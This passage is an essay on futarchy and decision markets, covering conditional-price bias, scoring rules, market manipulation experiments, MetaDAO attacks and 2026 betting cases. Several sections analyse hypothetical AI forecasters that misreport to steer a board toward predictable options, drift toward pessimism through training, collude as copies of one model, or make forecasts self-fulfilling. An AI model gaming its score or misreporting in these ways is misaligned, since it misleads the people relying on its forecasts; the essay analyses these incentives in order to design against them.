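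Hanson's proposal to reject about 5 per cent of successful policies at random gives traders a reason to correct the estimate for rejection. Someone who buys 1,000 units at $0.52 expects to gain $80 if the city rejects the monument. Because a random rejection happens one time in twenty, the average gain is $4. That is a small reward for tying up $520, which suggests that the bets on rejection need a generous subsidy.

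Random rejection helps much less when approval still depends on facts that traders don't have. In the hospital example, refusing 5 per cent of purchases at random would raise the estimate for going without the reader only from 0.54 to about 0.546, because about 77 per cent of refusals would still come in lean years. Someone on Overcoming Bias asked whether bets should count only when the decision was random. That rule would be necessary in the hospital example. Hanson says his version leaves a possible bias in the estimates for policies that pass.

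The critics are right that a conditional price doesn't estimate a decision's effect unless the people running the market arrange for it to, but they haven't shown that futarchy must choose badly. When prices control the decision at a known moment, after all the relevant information has come out, the winning option's price should be close to its causal value. The prices of options that nobody expects to win are much less reliable, and so is the gap between two prices as a measure of how much a policy would help. This matters for Hanson's test, which requires a clear gap.

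### Betting only on random decisions

The most reliable remedy is to sometimes choose the policy at random, as a medical trial randomly assigns who gets the drug. In an article he quotes on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines a decision-maker who rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to decide on the policy. Traders bet on the outcome, and their bets count only when the coin is flipped. The other 35 times in 36, the bets are void and the decision-maker is free to use the market prices in deciding. Dynomight describes the same scheme with a 20-sided die. The coin flip makes the choice of policy independent of the circumstances, so in these markets P(A|B) equals P(A|do(B)).

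Traders gain less from studying a question when decisions are rarely made at random, because their bets count only when they are. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes to randomise only 0.1 per cent of the time and make the subsidy a thousand times larger. Instead of spending $10,000 on a market, the organiser would promise $10 million if the bets count, and pay an insurer slightly more than $10,000 to cover the promise. Alternatively, an organiser could run 1,000 markets at once and settle one chosen at random, which would let traders back all their bets with the same money. Readers of the post objected that traders' own money would also be tied up in markets that almost never pay out. Sharing the money across markets partly answers this objection, but only if the organiser has a thousand decisions to make.

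The same post argues that real decision-makers are already somewhat random. If Apple's chief executive hires an awful designer, the share price needn't fall if everyone is sure he would reverse the decision in response, but it does fall because he might not. This kind of randomness is a poor substitute for deliberate randomization. A leader may ignore the markets because of a crisis, in which case the decision is still evidence about conditions at the time.

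Some actions can't be decided by a coin toss. A person who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple sue at random. A city can choose at random whether to try to build a tunnel on budget, but not whether it succeeds. For elections, Hanson has suggested bets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, when chance more or less picks the winner. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that a close result can itself affect what happens next. A candidate who disputes close elections might cause riots after a narrow defeat but not after a clear one.

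### A forecaster that steers the choice

The problems described so far come from what the bets pay for, and they arise even when traders are honest. Replacing the traders with a single AI forecaster adds another problem, even if the forecaster, unlike the traders discussed later, doesn't care which option wins.

Suppose option A has a 50 per cent chance of success and option B has a 10 per cent chance. The board always takes the option with the higher forecast and pays the forecaster 1 minus the squared error.

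| Forecasts | Board's choice | Forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% | A | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 |

The forecaster earns more by lying about A. The board never tries A, so it never scores the lie. It scores only the forecast of 10 per cent for B, which is honest, so an auditor who checked the forecaster's record would find it excellent.

The quadratic score can reward a lie even though it is proper. Properness guarantees that honesty is best for a question whose answer the forecaster can't affect. Here the forecaster also influences which question the board will ask, and it scores best on the most predictable one. B is easy to forecast because it almost always fails.

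Markets have the same fault, which Tuomas Sandholm and Abraham Othman first noticed in 2010. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example. A company will invest in either solar or wind, whichever is more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't changed the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and her correction earns her 2/9 on average. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

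Othman and Sandholm also proved that under the "take the highest" rule, no scoring formula for a decision market can make honesty the best strategy for every expert. The trader in the proof is neutral and fully informed, so better information would not solve the problem. It remains open in practice, and *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), a research plan for markets that help groups reason together, cites it as a sign that using prediction markets to make real decisions is hard.

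### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues found what it takes to restore honesty. The board must give every option some chance of being its choice, however high or low the forecasts, and divide the score by that chance. If it picks an option with probability q and the usual score is S, the forecaster receives S ÷ q when the board picks that option and nothing for it otherwise. On average this comes to

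q × (S ÷ q) = S.

The probability that the board chooses A cancels out, so the forecaster expects the same reward for its forecast of A however likely that choice is. It therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice.

Suppose the board takes the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the lower one 10 per cent of the time. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 for A and 0.91 for B, a total of 1.66. If it reports 5 per cent for A, its expected score for A falls to about 0.55 and the total to about 1.46. The lie still makes the board choose B nine times in ten, but it now lowers the forecaster's expected total by 0.20.

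Wang and Pfeiffer show that traders can get the same incentives from ordinary-looking assets. A share in an option that the board picks with probability q pays $1 ÷ q instead of $1 if the trader is right. They add that forecasters only have to trust that q won't be zero, and don't need to know its value in advance.

Keeping the forecasts honest in this way lowers the board's success rate from 50 to 46 per cent in this example, because the board sometimes chooses B on purpose. If it reduced q to 1 per cent, it would succeed 49.6 per cent of the time, but it would have to multiply the score for B by 100 whenever it chose B. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) points out that small probabilities make rewards erratic and expose the organiser to large losses. An AI forecaster that learns from such rewards would probably need many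 more examples, since most of what it learned about rarely chosen options would come from a few very large scores.

The guarantee assumes that forecasters care about their average reward and not about risk. It also covers only one forecast at a time, and Chen and colleagues note that an expert who trades repeatedly may still mislead others early on and profit by correcting them later. The board must also carry out the bad option when chance selects it. A hospital might accept this when choosing between two similar scan readers, but it couldn't give patients a treatment that it expected to kill them. It could, however, leave such a treatment off the list.

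### Paying for the result

A board that refuses to randomise can ask a single expert for a recommendation instead of conditional estimates. Chen and colleagues show that the board can get an honest recommendation this way if its payment makes the expert want what the board wants. The simplest such payment, which Wang and Pfeiffer credit to Othman and Sandholm, is a share of the proceeds. An expert paid $1 for success expects to earn 50 cents by recommending A and only 10 cents by recommending B.

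Formulas known as decision scoring rules add an honest forecast for the recommended option. Let r be the forecast for that option and let y be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. One such rule pays

2ry − r².

If the true probability is p, the expected payment is largest when the report r equals p, where it is p². The forecaster expects 0.25 if the board takes A and 0.01 if it takes B, so it has an incentive to get A chosen and to report A's true probability of 50 per cent. The payment is what someone would earn by buying up to two shares in the project bit by bit, at prices rising from zero, and stopping when the price reaches r. It also equals the result y minus the squared error, and adding y to the score in this way is enough to remove the reward for choosing a predictable failure.

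Under a decision scoring rule, the board learns which option is best and how good it is, but it can't rely on the other forecasts. If the forecaster puts B at 40 per cent instead of 10, the board still takes A and the payment doesn't change, so the forecaster gains nothing by lying about B or by working out the truth. In futarchy as Hanson designed it, people choose the goal and forecasters only predict. An AI forecaster that earns more when y is high also has a reason to pursue the goal.

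Competition can remove the incentive to steer without giving the forecaster this stake. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) studies two AI predictors in a zero-sum contest, where one gains only what the other loses. An option that is easy to predict helps both equally, so neither gains by pushing the board towards it. The method worked in a toy environment. It requires that the two AIs have much the same information and don't cooperate, and cooperation may be hard to prevent if they are copies of one model.

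### Scoring against a proxy

All the problems with steering come from scoring forecasts against the result of the chosen option. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring them against a private signal held by the decision maker instead. For example, a company choosing between two product lines has an imperfect signal about which will succeed, such as its own market research. Experts forecast what that signal is, and the company scores them immediately. It then combines their forecasts with its signal and always takes the better option. Since the scores don't depend on the choice, nobody gains by influencing it.

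Suppose a product has an even chance of success, and each person's signal is right two-thirds of the time. An expert who has seen a good signal puts the chance of success at 2/3. She should then put the chance that the company's signal is also good at

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

The company can calculate 2/3 from 5/9 if it knows how reliable the signals are, or it can learn the relationship from experience. In a simulation with two options and three agents, their forecasts settled after about five million rounds. From then on, the company chose as well as an ideal statistician who could see all the signals.

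The simulation is far simpler than any real policy. The method also requires signals that are independent given the product's true quality, and it fails if the experts find out the company's signal or collude with whoever supplies it. A company without its own signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of the profits. It can also get one by paying two experts for agreeing with each other, with a correction that stops them from giving the same answer every time.

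For the scan reader, the hospital could run a small secret trial of both systems and ask the forecaster to predict the results. The hospital could score both predictions within weeks, including the one for the system it then rejects. But the forecaster would have no incentive to reveal anything the trial can't detect. Even if it knew that the reader would make radiologists careless after two years, it would gain nothing in a six-week trial by warning the hospital.

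### An AI forecaster scored only on approved options

Many organisations would score an AI forecaster only when they approve a proposal, because a rejected proposal leaves nothing new to measure. Suppose the forecaster receives minus the squared error after an approval and zero after a rejection. Each approval lowers its total score, so it does best by making every proposal look bad. If it receives 1 minus the squared error instead, each approval earns it nearly 1, while a rejection still earns zero. A forecaster that expects 0.55 from the scan reader, against 0.58 for the old system, would then gain by reporting 0.60 to win approval. Adding a constant to the score wouldn't change the reports of a forecaster that is always scored, but here it determines whether the forecaster favours approval or rejection.

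Scoring forecasts for the status quo as well removes this imbalance, but forecasters still have a reason to favor the familiar option. Suppose results typically differ from the forecast by about 0.02 under the hospital's old system and 0.10 under the new one. The typical squared errors are then 0.0004 and 0.01, so a forecaster who persuaded the hospital to keep the old system would expect a squared error about 25 times smaller.

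An AI could do this without planning to, because training strengthens whatever earns higher scores, and slight pessimism about unpredictable options would earn them. Training couldn't reward this in the language model that Turtel and colleagues trained, because its forecasts had no influence on the news events it was predicting. A developer could remove the reward for steering by training a forecaster only on questions it can't affect and never updating it on the decisions it informs. This wouldn't remove decision selection bias, because the estimates of a model that learns from hospitals that chose to buy scan readers will also reflect those hospitals' wealth.

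Random choice deals with both problems, and it is most practical where decisions are small, frequent and reversible. A group of 40 hospitals could follow the forecasts at 36 of them and decide at random at the other four, scaling the forecaster's scores to account for the random choices. After a few years, it would know whether the forecaster's estimates show the effects of the group's decisions. A government deciding whether to go to war could not choose at random, so it would have to rely on Hanson's other precautions, above all giving the forecaster everything the decision-makers know.

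## Whether interested traders can distort the estimate

The developer of the Riverside towers stands to make millions if the city approves the plan. He can try to win approval by buying in the market for the plan until the price is high enough for the plan to pass. People have tried to move betting prices for political reasons before. *When Predictions Become News* recounts that when a German newspaper was publishing the prices of a betting market on the 1999 Berlin state election, one party's headquarters emailed its members urging them to bet in it.

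Hanson expects such attempts to fail in futarchy. He even argues that a manipulator can make prices more accurate.

### Hanson's argument

If the developer offers 0.66 for units that other traders think are worth 0.58, they can sell to him and expect to earn eight cents a unit. They hold back only if they suspect that he knows something they don't. His purchases therefore have a lasting effect only if they mistake him for an informed trader.

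An interested trader is less likely to distort the estimate when other traders know what he wants. If they expect his buying to raise the price by 0.03, they will sell enough to bring it back down. But they can't correct for what they can't predict. He may spend more than they expected, or a rival may be pushing the price the other way. To the other traders, this is noise, meaning trading unrelated to the plan's merits.

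Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, added a manipulator to a type of market model developed by the economist Albert Kyle. In this model, when other traders are unsure what price the manipulator is aiming for, the average target has no effect on prices. More uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate, because better-informed traders can profit from the noise it adds.

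A simple version of Kyle's model shows why. Some traders know an asset's true value, others trade at random, and a market maker who can't tell them apart sets the price from their combined orders. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true value and u that of the random orders. With n informed traders, each expects to earn

σu ÷ (√n × (n + 1)),

and the price's error has a variance of σ² ÷ (n + 1). If σ is $0.10 and u is 10,000 units, a lone informed trader would earn $500. Nobody will study the policy if that costs $600. Now let a manipulator's unpredictable orders double u to 20,000. A lone informed trader would earn $1,000, so somebody does the research, and the variance of the error halves. A second researcher would bring their earnings down to $471 each, so nobody else joins.

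This argument requires other traders to have enough money to sell everything the manipulator wants to buy. Hanson points out that even Bill Gates owns only a fraction of the market's total capital, and Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* repeats the point. But a market on one city's housing plan has only the money its traders put into it.

Traders must also know that someone is manipulating the price and be uncertain only about how hard he is pushing it and in which direction. If they don't know, they may mistake his purchases for a sign of new information. And the bets must eventually settle, because people who sell at an inflated price profit when the true value comes out.

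### Manipulators in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the argument in 2006 with an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders together had enough information to identify the payout. In some markets, certain traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. According to *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), the manipulation failed because the other traders knew which way the bonus would push prices and allowed for it.

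A manipulator usually wants to influence somebody who is watching the price, so *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) added observers to the experiment. Traders exchanged assets worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a hint that was right two times in three. The observers had no hints, but they watched the trading and earned money if they guessed the value correctly. Some traders earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed a target value, which was unrelated to the true value. These traders tried to move prices, but they did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

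The manipulators in both experiments had to pay for their own trading losses. Deck and his co-authors removed that restraint. Their markets had one manipulator at a time, who knew the true value, held a third of all the money and earned money only by misleading the observers. The eight ordinary traders received hints like those in the earlier study. If six of the eight hints pointed to 100, the odds in favour of 100 were 2⁶ ÷ 2² = 16 to 1, so a market that combined all the hints would have had a price of about 94.

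Without manipulators, the correlation between average prices and these ideal prices was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders had extra cash. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so the average price carried almost no information. Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, and they ran only one session of 20 rounds for each condition. Still, someone with a large enough stake in a decision is in much the same position as the manipulators, because trading losses hardly matter compared with the gain from influencing the decision.

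Traders' offers remained informative even when the prices of completed trades did not. Hanson's test for dismissing a chief executive compares offers, so it might be harder to manipulate. However, a manipulator who knew the rule would presumably post misleading offers too.

Fear of manipulation can do harm by itself. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market. Futarchy avoids this problem because its rule follows the price whatever people suspect, but the same rule prevents anyone from disregarding a price that really is false. A hospital board that treats its forecasts only as advice could still ignore an accurate price or follow a false one.

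### How long a false price lasts

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, made bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them, to see whether other bettors would follow. The bets visibly moved the odds. A few people seemed to think that whoever placed them had useful information, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero.

In the largest field experiment, by contrast, much of the distortion remained after 60 days. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups on Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency they could convert into donations to charity. They bought "yes" in one group until each price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in another until each price fell by five, and left the third alone. This created a ten-point gap between the "yes" and "no"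 groups, which shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Other traders therefore undid less than half of the change in two months. This is partly because traders who dislike risk will bet only part of their money on a correction, and partly because some traders treat the price as evidence and change their own minds. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and the traders reversed only about 40 per cent of a manipulator's change to the price. When the traders trusted the price completely, they reversed none of it.

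Markets with at least the median number of traders reversed 33 per cent of the change in a week, compared with 17 per cent for the rest. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, reversed 47 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for other markets, though this difference could be due to chance. Camerer's bets may have had so little effect because racetrack bettors see similar races over and over and probably agree on roughly what the odds should be. Traders pricing a new housing law have no such history and may have no other forecast to compare with the price.

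The Manifold markets were tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any in which a push would have cost more than the equivalent of $2, so traders could gain very little by correcting the price. They later repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, using four-point pushes that cost $15.72 on average. Traders again reversed a substantial part of the change, but prices in the "yes" markets stayed above those in the "no" markets throughout the week.

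These results don't refute Hanson, because nothing important depended on the prices and the traders had no reason to suspect a manipulator with a known aim. He would expect a market that controls a decision to attract more money on both sides. *When Will Manipulation of Public Prediction Markets Begin to Work?* argues that a manipulator can distort a price only temporarily, and that maintaining the distortion costs more as informed traders arrive. But someone who wants to control a decision needs to maintain the distortion only until the decision is made.

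In Hanson's illustration, that takes two weeks. A trader could push the new policy's price up and the status quo's price down by 0.05 each, adding 0.10 to the difference between them. If other traders reversed this as slowly as they did on Manifold, about 0.075 would remain after a week, enough to make the new policy look better even if the status quo were truly ahead by 0.04.

### Bets that the manipulator never pays for

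Decision markets have another weakness that ordinary prediction markets lack. The organisers cancel every bet on the option they don't choose, so a trader who distorts that option's price may lose no money.

Suppose the Riverside plan is worth 0.58 on the city's welfare measure and the status quo is worth 0.60. The developer can raise the plan's price or lower the status quo's price.

| The developer's trade | If the plan passes | If the plan fails |
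|---|---|---|
| Buys 100,000 units of the plan at $0.63 | He loses $5,000 on average | He gets his money back |
| Sells 100,000 units of the status quo at $0.55 | The sale is void | He loses $5,000 on average |

If he lowers the price of the status quo and succeeds, he pays nothing. He loses money only if the plan fails.

Few people will bother to correct the price of an option that seems certain to lose. Someone who buys the status quo at $0.55 from the interested trader gains five cents a unit only if the plan fails. If the plan has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the average gain is a quarter of a cent a unit. Helius similarly reports that at MetaDAO, markets for proposals that traders expect to fail tend to become "nihilistic and noisy".

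Hanson's plan to reject 5 per cent of successful proposals at random would set a minimum price for the manipulation, because the developer would lose $5,000 in one case out of twenty, or $250 on average. This is trivial next to the profit on a row of apartment towers. Dynomight's method enlarges the bets that count after a random decision. Making them 20 times larger here would restore the average loss to $5,000, but traders would have to put up much more money to guarantee their bets.

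### Two attempts at MetaDAO

MetaDAO runs a "pass" market and a "fail" market in its own token, META, for each proposal. In its early design, a proposal passed if the token's ten-day average price was more than 5 per cent higher in the "pass" market. Traders split their money and tokens into "pass" and "fail" versions, much as in Hanson's scheme, and the losing versions become worthless, as the security firm Neodyme explains.

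One trader, Ben Hawkins, proposed that MetaDAO sell him 1,500 newly created tokens for $50,000, or $33.33 each. The market price was between $55 and $60, so on paper he stood to gain between $32,500 and $40,000 at the expense of existing holders. Helius reports that he committed more than $250,000 to pushing up the price in the "pass" market. Other traders didn't follow his price increases far enough for the proposal to pass. His later proposal to buy 500 tokens also failed.

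Helius takes Hawkins's failed attempt as evidence that markets like MetaDAO's are hard to manipulate. But the attempt also cost him little. His purchases in the "pass" market were void once the proposal failed, so he kept his money and could afford to try again.

In the next attempt, on 31 July 2026, somebody proposed that Umbra, a privacy project that uses MetaDAO's markets, transfer its $1.57 million treasury to the proposer's own account. Blockworks Research's *The Market Said No* reports that the attacker first raised the "pass" price with a series of small purchases. The attacker then sold $103,600 worth of tokens in the "fail" market, which drove the price there down to $0.26 and let other traders buy "fail" tokens for less than they were worth. One of those traders sold $86,000 worth of "pass" tokens, 67 more trades followed in eight minutes, and the "pass" price dropped back below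 the "fail" price. The attacker soon stopped trading, and the proposal failed with the "pass" price 17 per cent below the "fail" price.

The defenders' trades supported one another. Selling "pass" tokens was safe because the sale would be void if the proposal failed, and the tokens would lose most of their value if it passed. These sales also made the proposal more likely to fail, in which case the cheap "fail" tokens would pay off. The attacker used about $135,000 in all, but got back the part spent on "pass" tokens and lost money only on the tokens sold too cheaply in the "fail" market.

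A month earlier, another organisation, BonkDAO, had faced a similar attack with only a token vote to protect it. According to Blockworks Research, the attacker bought about $4.4 million worth of tokens, approved their own proposal while few others voted, and took an estimated $20 million. Unlike BonkDAO's voters, Umbra's traders could earn money by opposing the attack. They also had an easy question to answer, because a project is obviously worth less without its treasury. Their success is weaker evidence that traders would block a slightly overpriced contract.

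### A gatekeeper for proposals

Contracts of that kind are the main worry in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 essay about markets that judge proposals by an organisation's token price. The proposer of an overpriced contract receives the whole benefit, while thousands of token holders share the loss. A holder who thinks the contract is slightly harmful may still keep the token rather than sell it at the price offered. If too few people sell, a determined buyer can keep the "pass" price high. If the proposal fails, the buyer loses only the cost of submitting it.

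Proposers can also choose what to reveal. If they leave out important terms, a sceptic who bets against the proposal may be betting against someone who knows the terms are good. Vagueness can therefore keep critics out of the market whether the proposal is good or bad.

A proposer might also threaten to harm the organisation if it refuses. Accurate prices can then favour accepting the proposal, because the organisation would be better off giving in this time. But a firm policy of refusing threats might have prevented the threat from being made. A committee can adopt such a policy, but an organisation that must always take the option with the higher price can't.

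The essay concludes that people must screen proposals before trading starts and reject those that are vague or rely on threats. This creates a new risk, because the reviewers could admit their own harmful proposals and block everyone else's.

A reader of the essay replied that the problem may be more theoretical than practical. If an organisation let somebody take 2 per cent of its value, holders would expect others to try the same thing, so they would mark the token down by much more than 2 per cent and sell, which would stop the proposal. The essayist answered that every new proposal faces the same test, so passing one needn't make the next more likely to pass. The reader's argument works best when approval would change what people expect, as with an obvious theft, but an ordinary contract at a slightly inflated price might change nobody's expectations.

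Some of these problems are milder in Hanson's futarchy, because the bets pay out on national welfare and people don't need to own a token to trade. Vague proposals and threats would still be a problem. A hospital would lose little by adding a gatekeeper, since it already has managers who decide which suppliers to consider, but an organisation that adopted futarchy to avoid trusting anyone would lose much more.

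### Charging for influence

Another approach is to accept that traders care about the decision and give them a separate, paid way to influence it. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) presents a process for a group whose choice also affects outsiders. Each member values some projects more than others and may know something about how the projects would affect outsiders. The aim is to choose the project with the greatest total value for members and outsiders together.

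The members first forecast each project's effect on outsiders, using a prediction market or a similar betting scheme. Then they buy votes, and the cost rises with the square of the number bought. If each vote raises a project's chance by s, and a votes cost ca², someone who would gain v from the project does best by buying

a = sv ÷ 2c

votes. People therefore buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain. Three residents who each value a park at $30 will together buy more votes than a developer who values a road at $80, by 90 to 80. The developer will also pay more than twice as much as the three residents combined, because 8² is 64 and three times 3² is only 27.

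The forecasts enter the vote through simulated voters. If forecasters expect the road to bring outsiders $20 more than the park, these voters add $20 of support to the road, which then leads by 100 to 90. The final choice is random, with the leading project most likely to win. Because every project could win, the organisers can apply Chen and colleagues' correction to the forecasters' rewards, so a member can't increase the expected reward for a forecast by changing a vote.

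Members can still lie in their forecasts to help a favourite project. Monroe and Waggoner deal with this by making the forecasting stage large, so that even a small distortion of the estimates costs more than a typical member could gain. Members don't behave with perfect honesty at either stage, but the forecasts are close to accurate. With two projects, the share of possible welfare that the group loses is at most on the order of

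T^(−2/5),

where T is the total welfare at stake divided by the largest value that any one person puts on a project. If T becomes 32 times as large, the limit on the loss falls to a quarter of what it was.

The guarantee is therefore weakest when one person has a huge stake, as the developer does. It also depends on members knowing how much the others value each project, and on the organisers knowing enough about those values to simulate voters. Because the cost is the square of the number of votes bought, people also have an incentive to pose as several voters. Eight votes cost 64 units from one account but 16 if four accounts buy two each. AI agents would make extra accounts cheap to run, so the organisers would have to check who was behind each one.

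### When the traders are copies

Hanson's defence against manipulation relies on other people who see the mistake and want to profit from it. A market with a hundred AI traders may have far fewer such people than it seems. If the errors of any two traders have a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred traders are worth about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about nine.

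Copies of one model are likely to share many errors, because they learned from the same data in the same way. If they all overrate the Riverside plan, none of them expects to profit by selling it. The market will look healthy, with plenty of trading and a narrow gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. Hanson's original test requires a smaller difference between the options when that gap is narrow, so a shared error could be mistaken for a clear result.

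Shared interests among copies of an AI model would be more dangerous. When several people want to push up a price, each would rather leave the expensive trading to the others, as Deck and colleagues note of the early experiments. Copies with the same goal would have no such reason to hold back, since it wouldn't matter which copy took the loss. If they held a third of the money in a market, they could act like the single manipulator who made prices useless in the laboratory. Copies that work for different owners may well compete honestly, but training could still have given them a shared preference, such as for proposals that expand the use of their model.

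The organisers could limit the total amount bet by accounts using the same model, and pay extra to traders who use different models or none. They would need to know which model each trader uses, which is hard to find out when people trade anonymously.

A single AI forecaster has only its score to discourage it from lying, and the penalty for a small lie under a proper score is very small. If a quadratic score pays k(1 − squared error) dollars, reporting a forecast that differs by δ from what the forecaster believes costs it kδ² dollars on average. In the hospital example, suppose the forecaster believes that the scan reader will score 0.57, against 0.58 for the old system. It must report 0.62 to produce the gap of 0.04 that the rule requires, and this lie of 0.05 costs it 0.0025k dollars. If approval is worth $100,000 to the forecaster, k must be more than 40 million for honesty to be more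 profitable than lying. It would be far cheaper for the hospital to choose a forecaster that gains nothing from the sale, which rules out one built on the same model as the scan reader.

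## Whether a forecaster can make its own forecast come true

A forecaster that gains nothing from the hospital's purchase still gains from being right, and it can make itself right by causing the outcome it predicted. For example, someone who has bet that a bridge will close can damage the bridge. If people trust the forecaster, the forecast alone may be enough, because a confident forecast of a bank run can start one.

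### Doing harm to win a bet

Hanson expects sabotage for profit to be rare. In principle, anyone can bet against a company's shares and then wreck its factory, much as a homeowner can burn down an insured house. The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio put $20,000 into options that would pay if the company's share price fell, and set off destructive code on a thousand of its computers. He did $3 million in damage, but the company lost no data, its share price didn't fall and the authorities soon caught him. Hanson reasons that few people can seriously harm a company and that those few are easy to watch. Even fewer can harm a nation, and they could already profit from doing so in plenty of existing markets.

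It is harder to change a decision through sabotage than to make money from sabotage. Suppose the prices are 0.62 for a new policy and 0.58 for the status quo, and traders learn that a saboteur will lower welfare by 0.05 whichever is chosen. Both prices fall by 0.05, so the policy still leads by 0.04. To defeat the policy, the saboteur has to commit to doing the harm only if the policy passes, and either bet heavily that welfare will be lower under the policy or convince rich traders that the threat is real. Hanson thinks this is unlikely.

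His argument is strong for national welfare but weaker for the smaller measures he would use for most decisions. A local market might forecast one stadium's profits or one hospital's missed diagnoses, and a single employee might be able to change either. Harm can also be limited to one option without anyone committing to that in advance. For example, radiologists who resent the scan reader can ignore its warnings only if the hospital buys it. Traders who expect this will forecast worse results with the reader, and the hospital may reject it. The forecast would be accurate, but only because the staff were prepared to make the reader fail.

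### Three betting cases from 2026

Commercial prediction markets now take bets on many things that one person could change. On 6 April 2026, the reading from a weather sensor near Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris rose 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. Euronews (2026) reports that Polymarket apparently used this one sensor to settle its bets on the city's temperature. CNN reports a second jump on 15 April, with winnings of $14,000 for a bet on the first reading and $20,000 for one on the second. Euronews puts the winnings on the first at almost €30,000.

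The contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians from Météo-France, the French weather service, inspected the station before the service filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. According to NPR (2026), a trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Online rumours blamed a hairdryer, but the April reports gave no confirmed cause. *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) reports that in July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, partly because some of its wagers could be manipulated.

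If someone did heat the sensor, this was outcome manipulation. The heat would not have changed the weather in Paris, but the bets paid out on the sensor's reading. The sabotage would have needed very little skill or money, unlike an attack on national welfare.

George Santos, a former US congressman, bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, an outcome he controlled. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) found that he took positions, moved the price with social media posts about his plans, some of them misleading, and then sold at a profit. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) explains that he agreed to pay $35,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The exchange Kalshi, which forbids its members to trade on events they can influence, banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, about four times his profit,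 according to its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026). The findings describe how he manipulated the price, though he could also have decided the outcome.

Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, bet on which words President Trump would use in speeches. The CFTC found that he had misused information from his government job, according to ABC News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator to pay $172,000 to settle CFTC probe* (2026). Renshaw (2026) reports that he traded between December 2025 and February 2026 and must repay $107,539 and pay a $65,000 penalty. Perez knew the words in advance, but the CFTC didn't find that he had changed them. His bets probably made the prices more accurate, which is why Hanson wants insiders to trade in decision markets. A speechwriter who made the same bets could have won them by writing those words into the speeches.

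These cases weaken the reassurance Hanson takes from history. People rarely sabotage a large company to win a bet, but fixing the outcome is much easier when it depends on one sensor or one man's diary. The cases don't refute him, though, since nobody damaged a nation or swayed a public decision.

### When publishing a forecast changes the odds

An AI system that only answers questions can't heat a sensor, but people may act on its answers. Suppose the hospital has bought the scan reader and wants to know whether most of its radiologists will still be using it in a year. They are more willing to learn a system that they expect to last, so a published forecast affects the result. Let f(p) be the chance of the event after the hospital publishes a forecast of p. The forecast is a fixed point, meaning that publishing it makes it exactly right, if

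f(p) = p.

Take f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p. If the forecast is 0, the chance is 20 per cent, and if the forecast is 1, the chance is 90 per cent. The only fixed point is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. A forecaster paid by the quadratic score wants the lowest expected squared error:

| Published forecast | True chance afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
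| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing that the reader is certain to survive, although the true chance is then only 90 per cent. Even a forecast of 0, which is 20 points too low, scores better than the honest forecast.

Normally a forecaster can't reduce the part of its expected error that comes from the event's own uncertainty. Here, reporting 1 adds an error of 0.01 for misreporting but lowers the error from uncertainty from 0.22 to 0.09. The forecaster therefore scores better by making the event more predictable, whether or not this is good for the hospital. If f(p) were 0.1 + 0.7p, the fixed point would be 0.33, but the best-scoring report would be 0, which would lower the chance of survival from 0.33 to 0.1.

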